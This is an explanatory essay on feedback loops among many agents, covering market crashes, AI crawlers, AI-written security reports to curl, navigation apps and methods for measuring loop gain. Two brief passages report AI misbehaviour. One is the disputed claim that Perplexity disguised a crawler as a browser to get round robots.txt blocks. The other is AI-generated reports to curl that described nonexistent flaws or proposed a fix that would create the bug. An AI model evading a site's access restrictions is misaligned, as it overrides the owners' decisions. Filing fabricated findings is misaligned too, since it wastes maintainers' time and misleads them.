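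It is easier to separate forced selling from news in bonds than in shares. Two gilts that mature at about the same time promise similar payments from the same government, so news about the budget should affect both similarly. If one falls further while LDI funds are selling it, the sales are a more likely reason for the difference than the news.

The Bank of England announced on 28 September that it would buy gilts. In a letter quoted in Wolf Street's *Bank of England explains why intervention wasnt pivot to QE* (2022), Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor, wrote that without the purchases, funds would probably have begun to wind up the next morning. Banks would then have sold the gilts they held as collateral, which could have started a self-reinforcing spiral. After the announcement, the yield on 30-year gilts fell by more than a percentage point.

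The Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools* credits the purchases with breaking feedback loops and giving LDI funds time. The rapid fall in yields supports this account, since the government's budget had not changed that morning. But the promise of a large new buyer would raise prices even in a market without a loop, so the size of the rebound doesn't measure g. It is also impossible to check what the banks would have done with their collateral without the purchases.

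### October 2025: automatic closures on crypto exchanges

On crypto exchanges, traders can use borrowed money to bet on prices through perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. The exchange applies a shared rule, automatically closing a trader's position when the collateral runs too low. On 10 October 2025, after sudden news about US tariffs, exchanges closed positions on a record scale. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's commentary, reports losses of about $19.3 billion across at least 1.6 million accounts and notes that people still dispute the main cause. Amberdata's *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counts $9.9 billion of forced closures, 70% of them within 40 minutes.

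In the preprint *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) estimated the loop gain, g, during this crash from the records of Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade. The gain is the amount of forced selling that each fall in price set off, multiplied by how far each dollar of forced selling lowered the price. In the half-hour after 8:50 p.m. UTC, a 1% fall led to about $59 million of forced sales, and sales of that size lowered the price by about 0.2%. That gives g = 0.2, the highest value of the day, compared with about 0.03 in calmer periods.

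The figure is surprisingly low for a record crash. One reason is that the exchange's own fund took over 63% of the forced sales without passing them on to the market. In the worst minute, it absorbed $576 million of the $641 million in forced sales. Garcia Seuma attributes the severity of the crash to the size of the initial shock, the number of positions vulnerable to it and the withdrawal of liquidity. The quoted cost of trading on Hyperliquid rose on average to between three and nine times its normal level.

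A second estimate in the paper, g = 0.12, is less convincing. It treats all $644 million of forced sales in the first half-hour as the initial shock and only the following $89 million as reactions. Automatic closures can follow one another within seconds, so many of the sales in that half-hour were probably reactions themselves.

Both estimates also cover only one exchange, Hyperliquid. Forced sales on Hyperliquid can lower prices on other exchanges and trigger forced closures there, which can then lower Hyperliquid's prices further, so the loop gain for the whole crypto market may have been higher. Measuring it would be difficult because Binance, another major exchange, no longer publishes records of individual forced closures, according to Garcia Seuma's earlier paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

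Hyperliquid also closed about $2 billion of profitable positions within five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). In this procedure, called auto-deleveraging, an exchange that cannot cover the losses of bankrupt traders in other ways closes profitable positions on the other side of the market. Traders who held these positions to offset losses elsewhere lost that protection in the middle of the crash.

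### Comparing the crashes

| Crash | Shared behaviour | Outside trigger | Size of move | Who withdrew | Share of fall due to reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Selling as prices fall | Trade deficit, takeover bill | 31% in four trading days | Arbitrageurs, dealers | About half |
| 2007 | Closing similar positions | Unknown | Losses on shared positions | Market makers (inferred) | Unknown |
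| 2010 | Buying and reselling quickly | European news, one large order | 5% in minutes | Automated traders in shares | Up to 88% |
| 2022 | Selling gilts to meet collateral calls | Mini-budget | Over one point on yields in four days | Dealers | About half |
| 2025 | Automatic closure of positions | Tariff news (disputed) | 18% between highest and lowest forced sales of bitcoin | Market makers, the exchange | 10–20% on one exchange |

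The estimates in the last column come from different methods, so the differences between the crashes are less certain than they look. The agreement between 1987 and 2022 may also be a coincidence.

The selling was concentrated in a few firms. Three portfolio insurers made about 70% of the group's futures sales on 19 October 1987, and three firms made 70% of the LDI sector's gilt sales in 2022. Hundreds of pension funds may each have been too small to affect the price, but the firms that managed their money were large enough to move it. These firms could have foreseen part of their sales' effect on the price from their own order books, without knowing anything about their competitors.

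Speed seems to matter as much as quantity. Kyle and Obizhaeva compared the fall predicted from the amount sold with the actual fall in five cases:

| Sales | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1929, forced sales by investors who had borrowed | 46% | 25% |
| 1987, portfolio insurers | 17% | 32% |
| 1987, one investor's futures orders three days after the crash | 6% | 22% |
| 2008, Société Générale closing a rogue trader's positions | 11% | 9% |
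| 2010, the Flash Crash order | 0.6% | 5% |

In 1929, lenders and brokers spread the sales over several weeks, and buyers had kept cash ready because they expected forced selling. The price fell by little more than half the predicted amount. The price drop exceeded the prediction most in the two cases where someone sold a large amount within minutes, and in both the price recovered almost as quickly. With only five cases, other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

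### What trading records can and cannot settle

Records of individual trades can show who sold, in what order and how much. They disproved a popular explanation of the 2010 crash, that high-frequency traders had abandoned the futures market. They are less reliable for showing what caused what, because that requires accurate timing. On the morning of 19 October 1987, many shares had not yet opened, so the published share index still included their Friday prices, and futures looked much cheaper than shares. The *Final Report* (1988) of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's inquiry calls this a "seeming discount". Arbitrageurs responded by selling shares, then hurried to buy futures when they realised their mistake, and the market rallied for an hour.

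Researchers can make the same kind of error. Garcia Seuma found that Binance timestamps some of its data at the start of each five-minute interval and some at the end. Combining the two without correcting for this produced a statistically significant causal pattern in the October 2025 data, but it disappeared once the timestamps matched.

Even with perfect records, a researcher who says that forced sales caused half of a fall has to estimate how the price would have moved without them. The estimate can come from a price-impact formula, similar assets or a simulated strategy. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) calculates what profitable traders on Hyperliquid would have kept without the forced closures. According to the paper, this result holds only within a model based on public data, which leave out parts of how the exchange settled its trades.

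The choice of episodes is also a problem, because Kyle and Obizhaeva studied five for which figures on the selling later became public, and that usually happens only when prices have fallen far enough to prompt an inquiry. If a common rule led to heavy selling on 50 days and buyers absorbed it on 49, someone who studied only the remaining day would find heavy selling before the crash but would not learn that it usually did no harm. On Friday 16 October 1987, for example, portfolio insurers sold $2.1 billion of futures, and the Task Force judged that the stock markets coped reasonably well.

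Comparing a crash with periods without one can change the conclusion. Kirilenko and colleagues could tell that high-frequency traders behaved normally on 6 May 2010 only because they also had data for the three days before. Garcia Seuma matched seven crypto crashes with declines of similar depth that didn't turn into crashes. The estimated loop gain had risen before the crashes, but it was above the typical level for the matched declines in only four of the seven cases, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. The estimate tends to rise after any large fall in price, whether or not a crash follows, so without the comparison the rise might have looked like a warning.

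## Records from websites, software projects and road networks

Outside finance, large numbers of agents also rely on resources that others provide, such as a website's servers, a software maintainer's time or a residential street. Providers of all three have restricted access after heavy use. To show a feedback loop, a record has to cover the agents' combined load, the provider's restriction and the agents' reaction to it. The reaction is usually the least well documented, although it determines whether the problem spreads.

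Suppose ten websites each receive 100 crawler requests a second and can handle 120. Two of them block crawlers. If all the blocked requests move to the other eight sites, each of those receives 125, which is more than it can handle, so they have reason to block crawlers too. If half of the blocked requests stop instead of moving, each of the eight receives 112.5 and can keep allowing crawlers. Counts of requests and blocks at the first two sites would be the same in both cases.

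### Websites and AI crawlers

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages in bulk, for example for a search engine, an archive or the training of an AI model. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in slides that its bandwidth use had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. In its April 2025 account, carried by The Signpost (2025), the foundation attributes much of the growth to programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models, and rules out human readers as the cause.

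Bots cost Wikimedia more to serve than people do. Wikimedia can often serve human readers from copies of pages cached around the world, but bot requests more often have to go to its main data centres. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, or about 3.4 times as much of this traffic per page view as humans. Growth in bot traffic also leaves less spare capacity for sudden surges of human readers.

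Wikimedia measured the load but partly inferred its source. It noticed that only a fraction of the resource-intensive traffic ran JavaScript code, as web browsers usually do. This distinguishes programs from people but does not show which programs were collecting training data.

Restrictions on crawling grew over the same period. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, audited the sites behind C4, a large collection of web text used to train language models. It examined the sites' robots.txt files, which list the pages crawlers should not visit. Within about a year, sites had fully restricted more than 5% of all the text in C4 and more than 28% of its most actively maintained and important sources. In July 2025, the infrastructure company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites and launched a scheme that lets owners charge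 for access.

Many of these restrictions may have little to do with load. A publisher that wants to sell its articles to AI companies has reason to block their crawlers even if its servers are idle. The audit recorded restrictions but not each site's traffic, so it can't show which restrictions were responses to overload. Slowing a crawler down should satisfy an owner worried about load, but not one who wants payment.

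Default settings can also make providers act alike. If the ten websites in the example all used the same company's default, they might block crawlers on the same day, even though none of them was overloaded.

In August 2025, Cloudflare reported a test with new websites whose robots.txt files told all crawlers to stay away. The AI search company Perplexity still gave detailed answers about the sites' content, and Cloudflare accused it of disguising a crawler as an ordinary browser. Perplexity disputed this, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells protection against crawlers. Even if Cloudflare is right, the test shows only that one company got round a block, not that blocks on some sites increased the load on others.

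### Software projects and machine-written reports

The project behind curl, a program that transfers data over networks, has a much fuller record. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes counts of the security reports it receives. He estimates that curl has thirty billion installations. From April 2019 until January 2026, the project had a bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws. According to Root.cz's *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení*, the bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

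| Period | Security reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 2024 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | One every 50 hours | Under 5% |
| April 2026 | About one a day | 15–16% |
| Several days in October 2026 | About ten a day | – |

The 50-hour figure comes from Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, the April confirmation rate from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and the October count from his weekly email of October 24, 2026.

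Many of the reports in the 2025 flood were false. One that Stenberg uses as an example described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. Since the spring of 2026, most reports have been accurate. The 2025 rate amounts to about 175 reports and fewer than nine real vulnerabilities a year, compared with 365 reports and about 55 vulnerabilities at the April 2026 rate. The 2026 figure fits the projection in Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) of at least 60 published vulnerabilities that year. Turning reporters away therefore meant missing far fewer real vulnerabilities in 2025 than it would in 2026.

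#### How many reports came from AI

The number of reports is better established than the share written by AI. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's submissions as "AI slop". He suspected that AI had written others too, but could not distinguish them from poor human work. LWN, a free software news site, reports that a form requiring submitters to declare AI use worked for three or four submissions, after which people stopped admitting it.

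By October 2026, Stenberg judged that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months, based on their language, length and detail (*ignore the slop*, 2026). An experienced reader's judgement is useful evidence but not a test, and "some part" could mean that a scanner did all the work or that a person used a chatbot to write up a flaw they had found. This distinction affects how maintainers respond. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects, found that maintainers did more to validate reports written with AI assistance, but followed up less on flaws that AI had discovered.

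One batch came from a free scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, which curl had joined. The service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on 5 November 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities, under a definition that curl had recently tightened, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg wrote that it might be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

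A surge in reports does not necessarily come from many agents, since a single sender delivered this batch, which had as many reports as curl had received in about three months of 2025.

#### What curl withdrew

Curl restricted reporting in several steps:

- At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, where it keeps its code. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.
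- From 1 July to 3 August it accepted no vulnerability reports, except from customers with paid support contracts.
- From 26 October it required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Only the more serious ones remained private. Curl also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, after a rise in AI-aided ones.

The link from load to withdrawal is unusually clear here because Stenberg, who helped make these decisions, explained them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he wrote that the large number of reports was the only reason for the October change. He also wrote that curl can't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because if it refuses to list a real one in the public CVE register of security flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it.

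A staff shortage also explains part of the withdrawal. Stenberg's October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describe open-source maintainers as understaffed and underfunded, and a larger team might have kept reporting open under the same load. But AI has also widened the gap between the cost of finding a possible flaw and the cost of checking it. In an example the slides quote from Contrast Security, an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much. Contrast Security sells security software, and the estimate assumes that someone reviews every finding.

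Maintainers have a new set of working hours each day, but their willingness to spend them on reports may recover more slowly, like the regrowing stocks in the shared-resource experiments. Before the July pause, Stenberg's wife had raised concerns about his hours. After it, he wrote that the team had "truly healed and re-energized".

#### What reporters did next

Reports to curl fell after it ended its bounty. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg suggested that the move to GitHub might be part of the reason. Root.cz gives a comparison from HackerOne in which reports to curl rose sharply over the four quarters before the bounty ended, while those to Ruby, Node.js and Rails stayed level or fell slightly. Stenberg thought curl's higher rewards and visibility had made it a more attractive target.

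But the second flood began after curl returned to HackerOne without rewards, so money can't explain it. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the better reports mainly to better tools. HackerOne had changed almost nothing, and projects that did not use it saw the same improvement. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Because tools improved so soon after the bounty ended, it is impossible to tell from the record how much ending the bounty alone would have reduced reports.

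The July pause is a better test. Curl had been receiving more than one report a day, so if reporters had saved their findings during the 33-day closure, at least 33 should have been waiting. In his email of August 8, 2026, Stenberg counted only seven in the first week after reopening, about the usual rate. So most of the missing reports had not been saved for the reopening. The reporters may have stopped looking or turned to other software.

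If reporters turned to other software when curl paused security reports, the pause added to other maintainers' work. Stenberg belonged to several security teams that stayed open, and he wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the heavy flow of reports to those teams had not really slowed. Reporters may have moved there from curl, or reports may have been high everywhere for reasons unrelated to the pause. Telling these apart would require tracking individual reporters across projects.

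#### Fixes that attract more reports

Curl's own repairs may also set off new reports. As soon as it announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, Stenberg writes, many researchers use AI to search for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. Suppose that 15% of reports lead to a published vulnerability, and each publication attracts r further reports. The loop gain is then

g = 0.15 × r

With r = 2, g is 0.3, so 100 reports from other causes would grow to about 143. If r were about 6.7, g would be 1 and reports would keep coming until researchers ran out of flaws to find. Stenberg describes this reaction but gives no count of it, so r is unknown. Public handling might lower r by catching related mistakes before release, or raise it by giving researchers more material sooner.

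People who report software flaws also act alike because they use similar tools. Elektroniktidningen writes that projects may receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row, and that Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has seen this too. These duplicates take up maintainers' time. Tarreau argues that keeping such a flaw secret until there is a fix has become pointless, because anyone with the same tool could publish it the next day.

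#### Withdrawal elsewhere

Other providers have made similar decisions. Torvalds, who leads Linux, said duplicate AI-generated reports had made the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to a news headline cited in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). The headline links his complaint to a new public system. *Copilot or Culprit?* notes that Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward programme on 1 October 2026, and cites a news article that connects the pause with AI spam.

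Projects can also lose funding for bug rewards without having seen a surge in reports. On 27 March 2026, HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid out over $1.54 million since 2012. HackerOne said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Root.cz reports that the pause left Node.js without the source of its rewards, although reports to Node.js had been flat or falling slightly while curl's rose sharply.

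### Navigation apps and side streets

Navigation apps can overload a street by giving many drivers the same good advice. Suppose an accident slows a main road so that it takes 25 minutes, no matter how many cars leave it. A side street takes 12 minutes when empty, plus a minute for every 20 cars an hour that use it. The first driver to turn off saves 13 minutes. If the app always recommends the faster route, drivers keep turning off until 260 cars an hour use the side street. The side street then also takes 25 minutes, so drivers who use it no longer save any time.

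| Cars an hour on the side street | Time saved by each driver | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 130 | 6.5 minutes | 845 minutes |
| 200 | 3 minutes | 600 minutes |
| 260 | 0 | 0 |

The feedback is damping, but if data on delays reaches the app too late, traffic may swing between the two roads, as it does in the routing games.

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They combined GPS data and road networks with route recommendations from leading navigation providers, then varied how many drivers followed the recommendations. As more drivers followed them, traffic converged on fewer roads. When every driver followed them, routes were up to 14% less diverse than when none did.

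Carbon dioxide emissions fell when few drivers used the navigation services. Above a threshold of adoption that depended on the city and the service, the benefit disappeared or emissions rose. The results of a trial with a few drivers might therefore not hold in a city where everyone follows the same app.

Coordination might recover some of the loss. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a central routing strategy that reduced the time lost in congestion by up to 30% and saved individual drivers between one and three minutes. In the example above, such a strategy would have to keep half of the 260 drivers on the slow main road, even though each of them would gain by switching to the side street. Those drivers might prefer an app that let them switch.

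These road studies use real maps and routes, but they simulate how traffic responds. Real traffic counts are hard to interpret because population growth, roadworks and ride-hailing can make a side street busier, as can navigation apps. One study in the survey used a traffic model to compare San Francisco in 2010, before ride-hailing was widespread, with 2016. To measure the effect of navigation apps, researchers would need a similar estimate of traffic without them.

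In January 2018 Leonia, a New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour and blamed navigation apps for the through traffic. A state court struck down the rule later that year. The closure shows that a town may respond to through traffic by withdrawing access, but not how much of the traffic the apps had caused. It also does not show whether the diverted drivers returned to the main road or moved to streets in the next town, which would then have had a reason to close them too.

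## Measuring whether a feedback loop is present

Leonia closed its streets without knowing how much of the traffic came from navigation apps. Measuring a loop directly requires knowing how much agents change their actions when the environment changes, and how much the environment changes in response to those actions. Multiplying the two gives the loop gain, and Garcia Seuma estimated it this way for the 2025 crypto crash. Few people have the data for both. An agent's owner rarely sees what other owners' agents do, and a website operator sees the total load but not the reasons for it. Researchers have therefore developed methods that need less data, but each can give a false positive or a false negative.

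### Records of when events happened

Sometimes the only data are the times of events, such as price changes, requests to a server or bankruptcies. The Hawkes process, a statistical model that seismologists also use for aftershocks, divides such events into those that came from outside and those that earlier events triggered. The expected rate of events at time t is

rate(t) = μ + φ(t − t₁) + φ(t − t₂) + …

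Here μ is the background rate of outside events, t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of past events, and φ is the extra rate that each past event causes, which fades with time. The total area under φ is the branching ratio, n, the average number of events that each event triggers directly. An outside event triggers n others on average, those trigger n² more, and so on:

1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

At n = 0.8, one outside event leads to an average of five events, including itself, so 80% of events are reactions to earlier ones. If n reaches 1, that average becomes infinite.

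The formula is the same as for the loop gain, but n counts events regardless of their direction. If every fall in price triggered a rise that reversed it, n could be high even though the feedback was damping. A trader who splits one large order into hundreds of small ones also raises n, even if no trader is reacting to another.

The simplest estimate of n needs only the number of events in each of many long periods:

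n = 1 − √(mean/variance)

When events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the variance of their counts equals the mean, and n is 0. Triggered events come in clusters, so the counts vary more. With a mean of 100 events an hour and a variance of 2,500, n is 0.8.

Outside changes can produce the same variance. Suppose visitors reach a website independently, at an average rate of 50 an hour in half the hours and 150 in the other half. Hourly visits then have a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,600, so the formula gives n = 0.80, although no visit caused another. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026), which applies this method to bankruptcies, notes that the economic cycle could distort the estimate in this way.

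#### The dispute over financial markets

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated n for the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 Flash Crash. They used 24 million price changes from 1998 to 2010, divided trading days into windows of 10 to 30 minutes, and assumed that each event's effect fades exponentially. The estimate rose from about 0.3 in 1998–2000 to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007, which they attributed to automated trading. They then estimated n again after randomising the times of each day's price changes while keeping their number the same. These estimates were well below those from the real data, so more trading alone did not explain the result.

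Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted the same market over two-month windows, using a φ that fades much more slowly. They found n close to 1 in every year from 1998 to 2011. To explain the difference, they generated artificial data in which n was always 1 but reactions became faster over the years. When they applied the 2012 method to these data, n appeared to rise steadily from a lower value.

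A short window misses slow reactions, so the measured total can seem to rise when reactions have only become faster. At the rate of fading that Hardiman and colleagues estimated, about 68% of all reactions arrive within 30 minutes if the fastest take a second, and 84% do if the fastest take a hundredth of a second, even though the total number of reactions is the same. Both sides agree that reactions within half an hour became more common, but they disagree about whether the total increased.

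Filimonov and Sornette (2013) argued in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that longer windows can inflate the estimate of n because the background rate changes within them. They generated events that were independent within each day, with daily rates taken from the real market. The true n was 0, but fits over two-month windows gave values around 1 for almost the whole 14 years. Joining two periods that both had n = 0.5, but whose background rates differed by 40%, gave an estimate of 0.9. The usual test of whether the model fits the data did not detect the error.

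Inaccurate timestamps can also make independent events look like feedback. In some years, the data reached users in bundles about a second apart. When Filimonov and Sornette bundled independent events in this way and treated the recorded times as accurate to a millisecond, they estimated n = 0.86.

Later studies let the background rate vary. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) examined the E-mini and the euro–dollar exchange rate. Its estimates depended little on window length and were usually far from 1. Assuming a constant background rate made little difference over two hours but could add as much as 0.3 to the estimates over several days. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) had also rejected values of 1. Sornette co-wrote both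 studies and the 2012 paper, so they aren't independent evidence in the dispute.

More data may not settle the question. Herrera-Marín (2026) proves in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* that when some reactions are very slow, a finite record cannot reliably separate them from outside events. Under ordinary conditions, halving the error in n takes four times as much data. If reactions fade at the rate Hardiman and colleagues found, halving the worst-case error would take roughly 400 times as much. A better-fitting curve for φ doesn't solve this either, because moving slow reactions into the background rate hardly changes the fit.

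A Hawkes estimate is therefore more useful for comparing similar short periods than for judging how close a market is to n = 1. The same applies outside finance. If someone fitted the model to curl's security reports, a rise in reports caused by the release of a better scanning tool could look like reports triggering more reports.

### How similar the agents are

A regulator that can see what funds own can measure how much their holdings overlap. One common measure is the sum, across all assets, of the smaller of the two funds' portfolio shares. Suppose fund A has 50% of its money in asset X, 30% in Y and 20% in Z, while fund B has 40% in X, 10% in Y and 50% in W. Their overlap is 40% + 10% = 50%.

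How much one fund's sales hurt the other also depends on market depth. If each fund has assets worth 100 and A's sales lower the prices of X and Y by 10%, B loses 5. In markets a hundred times as deep, B would lose only 0.05 with the same overlap. A loop also requires B to react. A fund with borrowed money may have to sell after a loss of 5, while one without debt can wait.

For agents whose actions are visible, the effective number of agents is a more general measure. Setting σ²/M, the variance of the average of M independent agents, equal to the earlier formula for N correlated agents and solving for M gives

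effective number = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation between pairs of agents.

| Actual number (N) | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent agents can't exceed 1/ρ, however many agents there are. In a large population, even a correlation too weak to notice between any two agents greatly reduces the effective number. For 1,000 agents with a ρ of 0.01, the effective number is 91, but an owner who measured ρ as zero would put it at 1,000.

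A correlation measured in calm conditions may not hold in a crisis. Agents whose automatic sell orders share a trigger price can trade independently for months and then all sell at once. During those months, the effective number of independent agents is close to the actual number of agents. The average correlation over the whole record would barely show the simultaneous selling.

Similarity among agents does not show whether the environment responds to their actions. If a thousand people check the same weather forecast and take umbrellas, their effective number is close to one, but the umbrellas don't affect the rain. Similarity also does not show that agents react to the environment. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the crash was no deeper with hundreds of identical Luna agents. Feedback can also cause similarity, since agents that respond to a price they have all moved tend to act alike.

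### Switching whole groups at once

An experimenter can test whether the environment responds by changing what the agents do. Companies often test a new feature by giving it to randomly chosen users and comparing them with the rest. This works if one user's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, but in a feedback loop it does.

In the earlier side-street example, suppose a test gave the navigation feature to 20 randomly chosen drivers an hour. It would show them saving 12 minutes each, although nobody saves any time once everyone has the feature. A test that switched the feature on and off for the whole town on alternate days would show no benefit.

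Randomising individual users can also hide harm. Suppose half the investors in a test receive agents that sell when prices fall, and these sales lower the price by a further 5%. Investors in both halves lose that 5% on the shares they still hold, so comparing the halves doesn't reveal the loss.

Experimenters can avoid both errors by switching a whole region or period to the new policy. They can also vary the share of users who get the feature from town to town, using none, a quarter, half or all, to measure how its effect changes with adoption. Varying the share matters in cases like the simulated Italian cities, where navigation services reduced emissions only while few drivers used them.

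These designs have three main weaknesses:

- They provide few observations. Suppose average journey times differ between towns with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. With ten towns in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 4.5 minutes, so an effect of less than nine minutes would be hard to distinguish from chance, however many drivers took part.
- Effects can spread between regions. If drivers from a town with the feature clog the roads of a town without it, the two will look more alike than they should.
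- Effects can last from one period into the next. If drivers remember Monday's shortcut on Tuesday, Tuesday is not a clean comparison. Longer periods with gaps between them help, but leave even fewer observations.

Switches of this kind sometimes occur outside planned experiments. The halt in futures trading in October 1987 stopped most portfolio insurers from selling, and curl's July 2026 pause stopped nearly all security reports to the project. But each switch happened only once and was made for a reason, while other conditions were also changing.

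### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far one firm can change the people who use its system. For each thing the firm could do, such as deploying a different ranking model, take the average distance between users' data as they are and as they would be after the change. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

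P = max over actions f of the average over users u of distance(z(u), z_f(u))

Here z(u) is user u's current data, such as hours spent watching a kind of video, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with low P gains little from trying to steer its users, so it does nearly as well by learning from existing data. They compare such a firm to a price taker. A firm with high P may profit from steering.

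The effect of any single action gives a minimum for P, so researchers don't have to test every action. Hardt and colleagues give an example from an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from the second position to the first raised clicks by 0.0048 per view, about a fifth of the second position's average. P is therefore at least 0.0048 if the adverts one person sees don't affect what another person clicks. That assumption may be reasonable for adverts, but it fails for drivers who share a road.

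Performative power can also fail to detect a loop among many firms. In a model with two competing firms, Hardt and colleagues show that each firm's power can fall to zero, because users who dislike one firm's rule can go to the other. But if both firms change their rules together, users have nowhere else to go. Similarly, a thousand trading firms could each have a P near zero and still move the market together. To measure their joint effect, a researcher would need to treat the same change by all the firms as a single action. Even then, P measures only how the environment responds to the agents. To find out whether the agents react in turn, the researcher would need a separate test, such as the one in which Wang and Saxena asked models how they would trade after a fall.

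### Testing with more and more agents

Developers can look for joint effects before release by running the same disturbance with increasing numbers of agents. If a shock s ends as a total change R, the loop gain is

g = 1 − s/R

In the worked case at the start, each agent added 0.01 to g, so 100 agents were enough for g to reach 1. Suppose a tester doesn't know this, applies a shock of 1%, and measures the total fall with an error of up to 0.05 percentage points:

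| Agents in the test | Total fall | Estimated number of agents at which g reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11% | between 72 and 174 |
| 25 | 1.33% | between 90 and 113 |
| 50 | 2% | between 98 and 103 |

Small tests give imprecise estimates because a small group barely amplifies the shock. Estimating the limit from them also relies on g growing in proportion to the number of agents. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 200 DeepSeek agents gave a g of about 0.33, which would put the limit at 600 agents, but g was only 0.61 with 800 agents. The estimated limit can also be too high, as it would have been for the Gemini strategies that Willis and colleagues found to work well only in small groups. Testing each larger size is therefore safer than extrapolating from a small one.

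The test environment also has to react as the real one would. If a test website never blocks anyone, developers can't use it to learn when a real operator would start blocking agents. Developers also don't usually have access to competitors' agents, which will share the environment after release. If they use extra copies of their own agents instead, the test population will probably be more alike than the real one.

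### Early warnings

A system with amplifying feedback recovers more slowly from small shocks as g approaches 1. In the retraining models, each round multiplied the distance from the stable point by g. If a small random shock also arrives every round, the distance becomes more variable as well:

| Loop gain (g) | Rounds needed to halve a deviation | Variance of the deviation, if each shock has variance 1 |
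|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 |

The correlation between one round's deviation and the next also equals g. An observer who can't measure g directly might therefore watch for slower recovery, rising variance or rising correlation between successive observations.

These signs can appear without any change in g. Larger outside shocks increase the variance, and long runs of similar news make successive observations more alike. Estimates are also imprecise. With 50 observations and a true correlation of 0.9, the estimate is typically off by about 0.06, so it can't reliably distinguish 0.9 from 0.95. A longer record gives a more precise estimate, but g may change over that period.

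Some crises give no such warning, including the bank runs and sudden price collapses in the economic models described earlier. Damping feedback that is close to overshooting gives a different warning. Because g is near −1, successive deviations alternate between high and low, which an alarm set to detect rising correlation would miss.

Evidence from real crashes is thin. Filimonov and Sornette suggested n as a warning sign after comparing two sharp falls in 2010. On 6 May, the day of the Flash Crash, n had risen above its 95% level by 2:30 p.m., about 15 minutes before the worst of the fall, and it peaked at 0.95. On 27 April, when a downgrade of Greek debt caused a fall of similar size, n stayed in its normal range. They considered this a success because news caused the April fall, but an investor relying on n would have had no warning of it.

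Two events are also too few to show how often the signal gives false alarms. By definition, one reading in 20 exceeds the 95% level under ordinary conditions, which would be about four a day with a new estimate every five minutes. Hardiman and colleagues disputed the long-term rise but reserved judgement on the warning claim. Garcia Seuma's estimates of loop gain in crypto markets did not reliably distinguish crashes from comparable declines.

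Because crashes are rare, even an accurate alarm would usually be wrong. Suppose a crash occurs on one day in 200, and an alarm catches 90% of crashes but also goes off on 5% of ordinary days. Over 2,000 days:

| | Crash days | Ordinary days |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 100 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 1,890 |

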